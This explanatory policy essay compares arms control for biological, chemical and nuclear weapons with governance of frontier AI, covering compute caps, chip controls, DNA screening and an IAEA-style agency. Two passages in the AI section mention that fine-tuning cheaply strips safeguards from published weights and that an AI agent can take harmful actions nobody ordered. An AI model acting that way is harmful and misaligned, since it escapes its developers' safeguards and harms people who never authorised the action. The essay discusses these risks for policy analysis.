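President Trump had unexpectedly raised hopes that September when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. He saw a political opening in the speech, though no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem by itself.

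Little followed Trump's announcement. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) reports that American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 but submitted no working paper on the idea to the working group. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not describe the system Trump had announced.

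Software could help find inconsistencies in reports and public records in many languages without anyone having to enter a laboratory, which would avoid much of the trade-off between transparency and security. But the Soviet programme was hidden behind institutes that did real civilian work. If software had flagged one of them, governments would still have had only a suspicion and no agreed way to test it, which was roughly the position of the United States in 1980.

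The working group came much closer to agreement in August 2026. By the end of the session delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to support international cooperation. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the agreed parts lapse if the whole report fails, and these disputes remained:

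- **Verification.** Delegates disagreed over whether future arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States questioned that wording.
- **Exports.** Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the final decision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this question as deeply contested.
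- **Consensus.** A few delegations want the new bodies to decide by consensus too, which would let a single country block them. Iran and Russia had raised the main objections in recent sessions.

A compromise on verification shows how modest the aims have become. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, delegates accepted wording that the Netherlands had based on the treaty's first article, covering prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. The wording settles only what another working group may discuss about verification, which members were still negotiating after four years.

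Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, and that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain.

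The report is meant for the next review conference in 2027. The working group's chair has suggested that the conference put some decisions into effect at once, because the following one is not until 2032. Guthrie doubts that many members would pay for another four years of talks if these fail. Some delegates have privately suggested working through the Geneva Protocol instead. That would make it easier to investigate an attack but would do nothing about secret production.

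### A chemical ban with inspectors

The CWC came into force in 1997. It also bans by purpose, so a toxic chemical is illegal if somebody makes or keeps it as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Its negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide what governments must declare and where inspectors should go.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
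|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| What makes a substance illegal | A lack of peaceful purpose | A lack of permitted purpose |
| Lists | None | Three schedules, to guide declarations and inspections |
| Declarations | Annual reports that nobody checks | Compulsory, with inspections |
| Old stocks | Each member destroys its own, unsupervised | Inspectors verify destruction |
| Permanent staff | A small support unit | An international inspectorate in The Hague |

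The inspectorate belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition, the OPCW had verified the destruction of the world's entire declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States finished 16 years after its original deadline. Destroying old weapons safely was slow and expensive, and communities near the sites worried about the incinerators.

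Destruction was the temporary part of the job. Inspectors will go on visiting the civilian chemical industry for as long as the treaty lasts, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. How closely they watch depends on the schedule:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons. A member may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection.
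- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses. Companies must declare larger quantities and admit inspectors.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, and companies face lighter checks.

The treaty combines all three strategies by prohibiting the weapon, restricting a small group of chemicals to a tonne, and putting a large legal industry under stewardship. Before the pandemic, inspectors had nearly 5,000 industrial sites open to them and made about 240 inspections a year. At that rate, an average site would be inspected about once in 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier sites much more often. This would not catch every careful cheat, but a company cannot count on avoiding inspection, and a government has to keep its declarations plausible.

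The chemical industry accepted the kind of inspections that drug companies later resisted. American manufacturers helped design the inspections and lobbied for the treaty, partly because it restricts trade with countries outside it. To protect companies' secrets, the rules let them cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present. Like the X-ray sensor used to verify the INF Treaty, these measures let inspectors check compliance without learning much else. This would be harder in biology, where a legal vaccine plant and an illegal weapons plant may hold the same microbe.

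A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources, or being embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Challenge inspections probably deter less with each year they go unused.

### Syria and Russia

In August 2013 Syrian government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, killing hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. Under an American-Russian deal, Syria joined the CWC and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. Ships had carried these out of the country by June 2014, while the civil war continued.

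Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Government forces also used chlorine repeatedly. The treaty forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but it isn't on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals, and countries can still make it because cities need it to purify water. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave the organisation power to name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In September 2026 Syria was still dealing with what remained of his chemical weapons, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

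The ban also failed in Russia. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. In March 2018 Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after her partner found the discarded container of Novichok. In August 2020 the opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia, and the OPCW later confirmed that his blood and urine contained a nerve agent from the same family. Russia denied carrying out either attack.

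The inspectors had certified what Russia showed them, and a few grams for an assassination are far easier to hide than 40,000 tonnes for a war. Members responded to the Salisbury attack by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had extended the schedules. The attacks were already illegal because the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Listing the agents required members to declare them, but Russia could still deny having any.

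### Useless weapons or a taboo?

Sceptics think governments gave up these weapons because they had little use for them. Gas drifts with the wind, trained troops can wear masks and suits, and germs may take days to act and can infect the attacker's own side. Nuclear weapons offered a more dependable threat. The history of the BWC fits this explanation well, since Nixon's advisers said much the same before there was a treaty. So does the end of the American chemical arsenal, which the U.S. Department of War called an "obsolete stockpile" in *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations*.

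The political scientist Richard Price has argued that limited military usefulness doesn't fully explain why states renounced chemical weapons. Armies normally improve clumsy weapons instead of promising never to use them, and chemical weapons acquired a moral stigma that machine guns and bombers did not. Governments that break the bans seem to feel this stigma, because they lie about their violations. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat for deaths caused by an anthrax leak from a weapons facility, and Syria and Russia still denied attacks after investigators had gathered strong evidence. Secrecy also makes these weapons less useful, because a government cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it claims not to have.

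The explanations differ most over weapons that would have been useful. Iraq used gas heavily against Iranian troops in the 1980s, with real military effect, and murdered thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988. So gas works against unprotected people, and many governments have enemies who lack protection. Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1931 and suffered very little for breaking it, which suggests that the stigma was weak when powerful countries found it inconvenient. But few governments copied Iraq, and the CWC followed within five years.

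India is a good test of what the Chemical Weapons Convention added. India had denied possessing chemical weapons, but after joining the convention it declared about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed them under inspection by 2009. A government that simply thought its stock useless could have destroyed it secretly or left it in storage. The convention gave India a reason to declare its stock and let its neighbours check what it did. Sceptics can fairly answer that India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and no longer needed chemical weapons to deter anyone.

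Syria's case suggests that a ban can reduce harm even when a country cheats. After 2014 Syrian forces relied mostly on chlorine, which usually killed far fewer people than the sarin at Ghouta had. The loss of most of their sarin programme probably explains much of this shift, though the government also had reason to avoid another massacre that might bring American strikes. Assad joined the treaty only under threat of force, but inspectors then oversaw the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from the country, which air strikes alone could hardly have achieved.

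Low military value seems to be the best explanation for why governments were willing to negotiate the bans. Law and stigma help to explain why most governments did without the weapons afterwards, but neither restrained a government that badly wanted them and expected to get away with it. The Soviet programme fits neither explanation well, since Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having and the treaty did not stop them.

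The biological ban is harder to judge than the chemical one. Guthrie credits the BWC with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people feared 50 years ago. That may be right, but armies also found these weapons the least practical, so many countries might have left them alone anyway. There is no biological equivalent of the 72,304 tonnes figure for chemical weapons, because no inspector ever counted what the BWC's members had.

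## Can scientists and laboratories police dangerous research themselves?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no laboratory inspectors, so scientists, their universities and funding agencies handle most of the day-to-day control of risky biology. Biologists have some record of doing this well. In 1974 they paused a promising line of research until they could agree on how to do it safely, and people still cite this as proof that experts can govern their own work.

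### The recombinant-DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, and some soon worried that they might accidentally give harmless bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or cancer. The work needed only ordinary laboratories, many of them in cities. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. David Baltimore, who also signed the letter, recalled of some experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

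Nobody has shown that any university laboratory broke the pause. But the pause was unusually easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the work yet, and most of those depended on public grants. The researchers would probably have been the first to fall ill in an accident. They also expected the pause to be short, because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 150 people attended that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nearly all were life scientists, and several wanted no restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and universities could be sued if somebody got hurt. The next day a large majority voted for rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle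 that precautions should match the estimated risk. Most work could resume, but a few experiments would have to wait. The riskier kinds of permitted work required specially equipped rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and prohibited several kinds of experiment. A scientist who broke them could lose government funding. This moved self-governance closer to stewardship, since a body outside the laboratory could now withdraw permission. The NIH also wanted the research to succeed, so it had much the same conflict of interest as the IAEA, which promotes the nuclear technology it inspects.

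Over the next few years the early fears came to look exaggerated. Specialists at a 1977 workshop concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause epidemics, and government tests with a mouse virus were also reassuring. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. The NIH could relax the rules quickly because they were conditions of funding. Congress had considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them. A statute might have kept the 1976 rules in force for much longer.

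NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons off the meeting's agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use the same genetics. Containment rules protect against accidents and are designed for laboratories whose staff want to avoid them.

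Private companies were also outside the system, because the NIH could bind only the institutions it funded. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, opened the same year the guidelines came out. The NIH later invited companies to comply voluntarily, and many did, partly because they feared lawsuits and legislation.

The public joined the debate afterwards. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on the experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. The city set up a review board of residents, which met twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists. The riskier experiments were on hold for about seven months. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Towns from Princeton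 to San Diego held similar debates.

Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that made Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. The delay was short, and the industry flourished there. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and biotechnology grew just as fast around San Francisco, where most towns had no such ordinance. There is better evidence that public control did little harm than that the industry needed it. It is also hard to show that the extra inspections made anyone safer, since the NIH soon found its own rules too strict.

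### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but some experiments make a disease agent more contagious or deadly, usually to learn what changes might arise naturally and how to prepare for them.

By 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which they eventually extended to a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full.

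This pause looked like the one in 1974, but it came after the experiments and was a response to public alarm. The flu researchers also had less reason to be cautious for their own sake. An accident in the 1970s would most likely have harmed laboratory staff first, but an escaped flu virus could have harmed people everywhere, while the researchers got the credit for the discovery.

In 2014 American government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax and flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on flu and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when a health department panel began reviewing proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic germ.

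The panel was outside the laboratories, but it depended on funding agencies to send it projects and had reviewed only three by 2022. Its decisions were also hardly visible to the public, which learned from a report in *Science* that the panel had approved new work by the two laboratories at the centre of the 2011 dispute.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the oversight of dangerous research a national political issue, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote broader rules that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a stricter policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than a year.

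The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. These include making a disease agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and reviving an extinct one. Research that only might have such an outcome needs a recommendation from a single national review body, which is supposed to be independent of the researchers. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

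Scientists still make the first judgement. They must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and their institution certifies the statement. The review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" statements each year. A researcher who wrongly answered "no" would have at most a 25% chance of a random check on one proposal, and at most about a 58% chance of at least one check over three (1 − 0.75³). Funding agencies also look for mistakes, and the penalty is severe, so the risk of being caught may be enough to make most people careful.

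The larger gap is in oversight of privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report risky work even when others pay for it, but the policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Closing that gap would require new legislation.

Microbiologists have criticised the policy for other reasons. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit research that could help treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to an article republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). About half of the 40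 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Lipsitch's objection seems right. The policy replaces a list of named germs with a general description of risk, which covers new organisms much as the Biological Weapons Convention does. But researchers can't easily predict how a reviewer will judge "significant negative societal consequences". According to a footnote, they should weigh medical benefits against those consequences, but it gives no method for doing so. The policy also contains two deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, mid-November 2026 in one passage and January 2027 in another. The 2025 suspension remains until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

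### Checking DNA orders

Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by checking whether the sequence matches DNA from a dangerous germ or a gene for a toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A few thousand laboratories are hard to watch, but they share far fewer suppliers.

Gene-synthesis companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private developers produced screening software for these companies in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). An industry group formed in 2009 says its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 but didn't make screening a condition of federal research grants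 until 2024, and the executive order of May 2025 required that framework to be revised.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes who has to do what:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Federally funded researchers | Buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers |
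| Certified suppliers | Verify customers, screen all but the shortest orders, report unresolved concerns and keep records for at least eight years |
| Operators of approved screening software | Report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | Set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers and software |
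| Privately funded buyers, and suppliers that sell only to them | Nothing |

The testing is an improvement, because companies used to vouch for their own screening and the few outside checks had worrying results. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that some screening software missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Developers updated the software, but it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Neither study measured how many companies screen at all, and there seems to be no reliable public figure.

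*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be stopped 72% of the time. That would be a weak barrier if refused customers could simply try another supplier, so reporting each refusal to the FBI may matter as much as the share of suppliers that screen.

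Screening DNA orders costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut those that don't. This helps explain why major American suppliers want a law that covers the whole market. DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter asking Congress for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

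Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would do roughly that. The House bill dates from 31 August and has gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep access to American customers. She also warns that the industry could shape the rules to suit itself (regulatory capture).

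### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse for both. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists may be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They feared that immune systems and natural predators would not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The group included two Nobel laureates and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium the following year.

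Mirror life is a better candidate for prohibition than almost anything else in biology, because nobody has a mirror organism to give up and no industry depends on one. The expected medical benefits come mostly from individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs and which the 38 scientists did not want to ban. John Glass, another of the 38, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

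The scientists agree less about where to stop. Some of the work that might lead to a mirror cell is also useful for making mirror drugs, so an early limit would hold back some drug research, while a late one would let researchers come close to making the organism. Scientists are also divided over whether governments should legislate now, when the danger is still theoretical. No government had passed a formal ban by September 2026, according to the article on Huxiu. But a footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the research that federal money may not support. The scientists' request had become a binding rule for one large funder in 19 months. The rule doesn't cover private laboratories in the United States or anyone funded by another government.

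### Is self-policing ever enough?

Historians writing in Issues in Science and Technology argue that "self-policing by technical experts is never enough" to earn public trust. In their view, Asilomar was a small part of a longer negotiation that included the NIH, city councils and residents. They also describe an earlier failure, in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. When papers did become scarcer, Soviet physicists noticed, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government to act.

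Their other example, the polygraph or "lie detector", supports their argument less clearly, because the experts in this case needed more influence. The polygraph spread through police stations and workplaces with little regulation, although the evidence for it was poor. But scientists repeatedly reported that it was unreliable, which helped courts keep it out of most trials.

The best reply to the historians is that experts usually see a danger first and can act before any legislature does. Berg's letter appeared about a year after the first recombinant-DNA experiments became widely known, while Congress never passed a law on them. DNA companies were screening orders nearly two decades before the government required anyone to. The warning about mirror life came from people who understood the chemistry well enough to have attempted it, and an outside regulator would probably not have known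 there was anything to regulate.

Both sides are right about different stages. Experts have been good at raising the alarm and pausing work for a year or so, but much worse at keeping up restraint once the work brings prestige or profit. They also have no power over a competitor who disagrees or a government that wants a weapon. The DNA suppliers acknowledge these limits by asking for a law, and the voluntary commitments of AI companies have the same weakness.

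But outside regulators can make mistakes too. The NIH relaxed its early rules within a few years because scientists kept testing the assumptions behind them and the agency listened. The tuberculosis researchers whose projects stopped in 2025 are still waiting to learn which of their experiments the government considers dangerous.

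## How far does advanced AI resemble nuclear and biological technology?

Inspectors have checked nuclear plants for more than 60 years, while biologists still largely vouch for their own laboratories. Much of that difference comes from the technologies themselves. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a microbe in a flask may be meant for a vaccine or a weapon. Anyone borrowing rules for AI from either field has to ask which technology AI resembles, and in what respects.

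| Feature | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few, since microbes grow and equipment is common | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a finished model |
| Visibility of facilities | Reactors are easy to see, small enrichment plants less so | A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | The largest data centres are easy to see, but not what they compute |
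| Distinguishability | Low until late, though inspectors can measure the material | Low throughout | Low, since one model can serve both purposes |
| Integration | Niche | Niche in armed forces, wide in the economy | Wide and growing in both |
| Developers | Mostly governments | Universities, companies and governments | Mostly companies, with few at the frontier |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Organisms reproduce, but skills spread slowly | Anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost |
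| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Civilian value | Moderate | Very high | Very high |
| Does harm need a human decision? | Usually, apart from accidents | No, an escaped germ can spread | No, an AI agent can take harmful actions nobody ordered |

AI looks more like biotechnology in most rows. In the first two it is closer to uranium, and those rows matter a lot because nuclear inspectors depend on having something physical to measure.

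Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept them under their own control, whereas companies lead in AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) points out that this leaves Washington with a dilemma, because strict safety rules might slow the companies whose lead gives the United States a military advantage. Private companies can still be inspected, as those in the chemical industry are.

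*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. In both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions. But a missile does its damage within the hour. AI companies release their models to the public, which no government has done with nuclear weapons, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse the models.

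AI differs most from nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied. Klyman and Piliero note that a country helping another to build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can notice. A model's weights are a file, which is much easier to copy and send. Once a developer has published the weights, users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so a rule that binds only the leading companies may not keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long.

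### Are chips the new uranium?

The strongest parallel between AI and nuclear technology is that advanced chips resemble fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that both have peaceful and harmful uses, take a great deal of capital to produce, come in countable amounts, and pass through a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The data centres that house these chips are hard to hide, since the largest in 2026 can draw a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

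Chips are harder to track than uranium once they leave the factory. They give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China despite American export controls. A developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet.

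An inspector can tell from a sample of uranium how far it has been enriched, but an inspector who finds AI chips still has to learn what they are being used for. The same chip can train a dangerous model one week and run a customer service chatbot the next, so banning or seizing chips would hurt many ordinary services.

Better methods are a more serious problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to fourteen months. The pace may have changed since, but we can use the estimate to see how quickly a ceiling on training compute would lose its effect.

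| Ceiling, as a share of the compute that today's best model needed | Time until an equally capable model fits under it |
|---|---|
| One half | 8 months |
| One tenth | 27 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months |
| One thousandth | 80 months |

The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Governments could lower a ceiling on training compute every year to keep up, but it would then start to restrict university projects and ordinary businesses. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink in the same way.

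How much this matters depends on the danger. If governments are worried about a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, a ceiling on compute only delays the day when many people can train a model with that ability. If they are worried about superintelligence, controlling chips may help for longer, because whoever has the most chips also benefits from better methods and will probably get there first. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think export controls can delay a technology's spread but can't prevent it, in which case what governments do during the delay matters more than the controls.

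Chip controls are also much less effective once a model exists. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium, so a state that has stolen the design still has years of work ahead. A trained model, by contrast, can be copied any number of times, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Chip controls would therefore require good security for the model's weights, and they could do nothing about weights that a developer had already published.

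Chemical weapons may offer a better parallel than nuclear ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the controls on chemical precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Companies may still use many precursors under inspection. The paper also describes a comparison between banks and companies that rent out compute, since the activity governments want to regulate must pass through both. These parallels fit chips better than the nuclear one because they also involve a large legal trade. But inspectors can't determine a chip's past computations by looking at it, whereas they can test a chemical to see if it is a listed substance.

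### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think AI is the kind of technology for which arms control usually fails, because its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones and it is spreading through both armed forces and the economy. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that a military AI system will probably look like a commercial one, and that any sign of its purpose will lie deep in its code. Inspectors would therefore need access to its inner workings, but a government that allowed this might reveal much about its other weapons and its companies' products. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even once AI's capabilities are clearer.

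Klyman and Piliero agree that nothing separates peaceful from harmful AI, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast with nuclear technology, which they say has "hard lines between peaceful and military use". They describe plutonium reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet Japan has spent decades building a plant at Rokkasho to make reactor fuel that way. Nuclear negotiators can, however, limit a measurable quantity, such as uranium enrichment, which the Iran deal capped at 3.67%. The closest equivalent in AI is the amount of compute used in training, which is a much rougher guide to danger.

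Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI goes further than their evidence. AI isn't among the 24 technologies they studied, and their rules would probably have excluded it. They left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, and they describe AI as "an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities". That rule made sense for technologies that states had little reason to limit, such as electricity, but governments may have far more reason to limit superintelligence.

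A narrower agreement could also avoid much of the difficulty. Suppose two governments agreed only to cap the compute anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military, because the cap would apply to every model. They could concentrate on the few sites with enough chips for a very large run. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to accept intrusive inspections of a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, if the technology is niche and the inspections cover few activities. Very large training runs come fairly close to that description, which would put them in the same category as nuclear plants.

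Inspectors at a data centre that also serves the armed forces or ordinary customers will see much more than an AI model's training run, and the model itself may be among a country's most valuable secrets. Developers might also spread a run over several sites. A model's abilities don't depend only on one very large run, because developers can improve a finished model with further training or let it compute for longer before it answers.

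Researchers who have studied nuclear verification disagree about how serious these obstacles are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Mauricio Baker's argument that limits on AI might become about as hard to verify as nuclear limits have been, if inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Another work Hatz reviews draws on the INF Treaty to recommend making permitted AI systems technically easier to tell apart from restricted ones, much as the treaty's X-ray sensor did for Soviet missiles.

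The partial test ban of 1963 may be a fair guide to what a limit on large runs would achieve. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) also draws warnings about AI from the test-ban talks. The parties banned the explosions they could detect from outside, and the United States went on to conduct most of its nuclear tests underground. A limit on compute would give developers a similar reason to put their effort into smaller runs. So the narrower target probably escapes the dead zone, but only for a few years, and only while the most dangerous models need the most compute.

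### An IAEA for AI?

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backed a similar idea. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as an example, and in July 2026 he called for an AI standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). That September a candidate to succeed Guterres called for regulating AI much like nuclear weapons (AFP, 2026, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*). But the IAEA's own director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July that he opposed global control of AI.

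Supporters usually want such an agency to set safety standards, do technical research and inspect. Some would add a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries accept inspections in return for access to the technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA doesn't run export controls, which belong to governments and to arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An AI agency would likewise depend on governments to withhold chips from countries that refused inspection. The bargain must also offer countries something they can't get elsewhere. If open-weight models are good enough for most purposes, many countries will have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for better ones.

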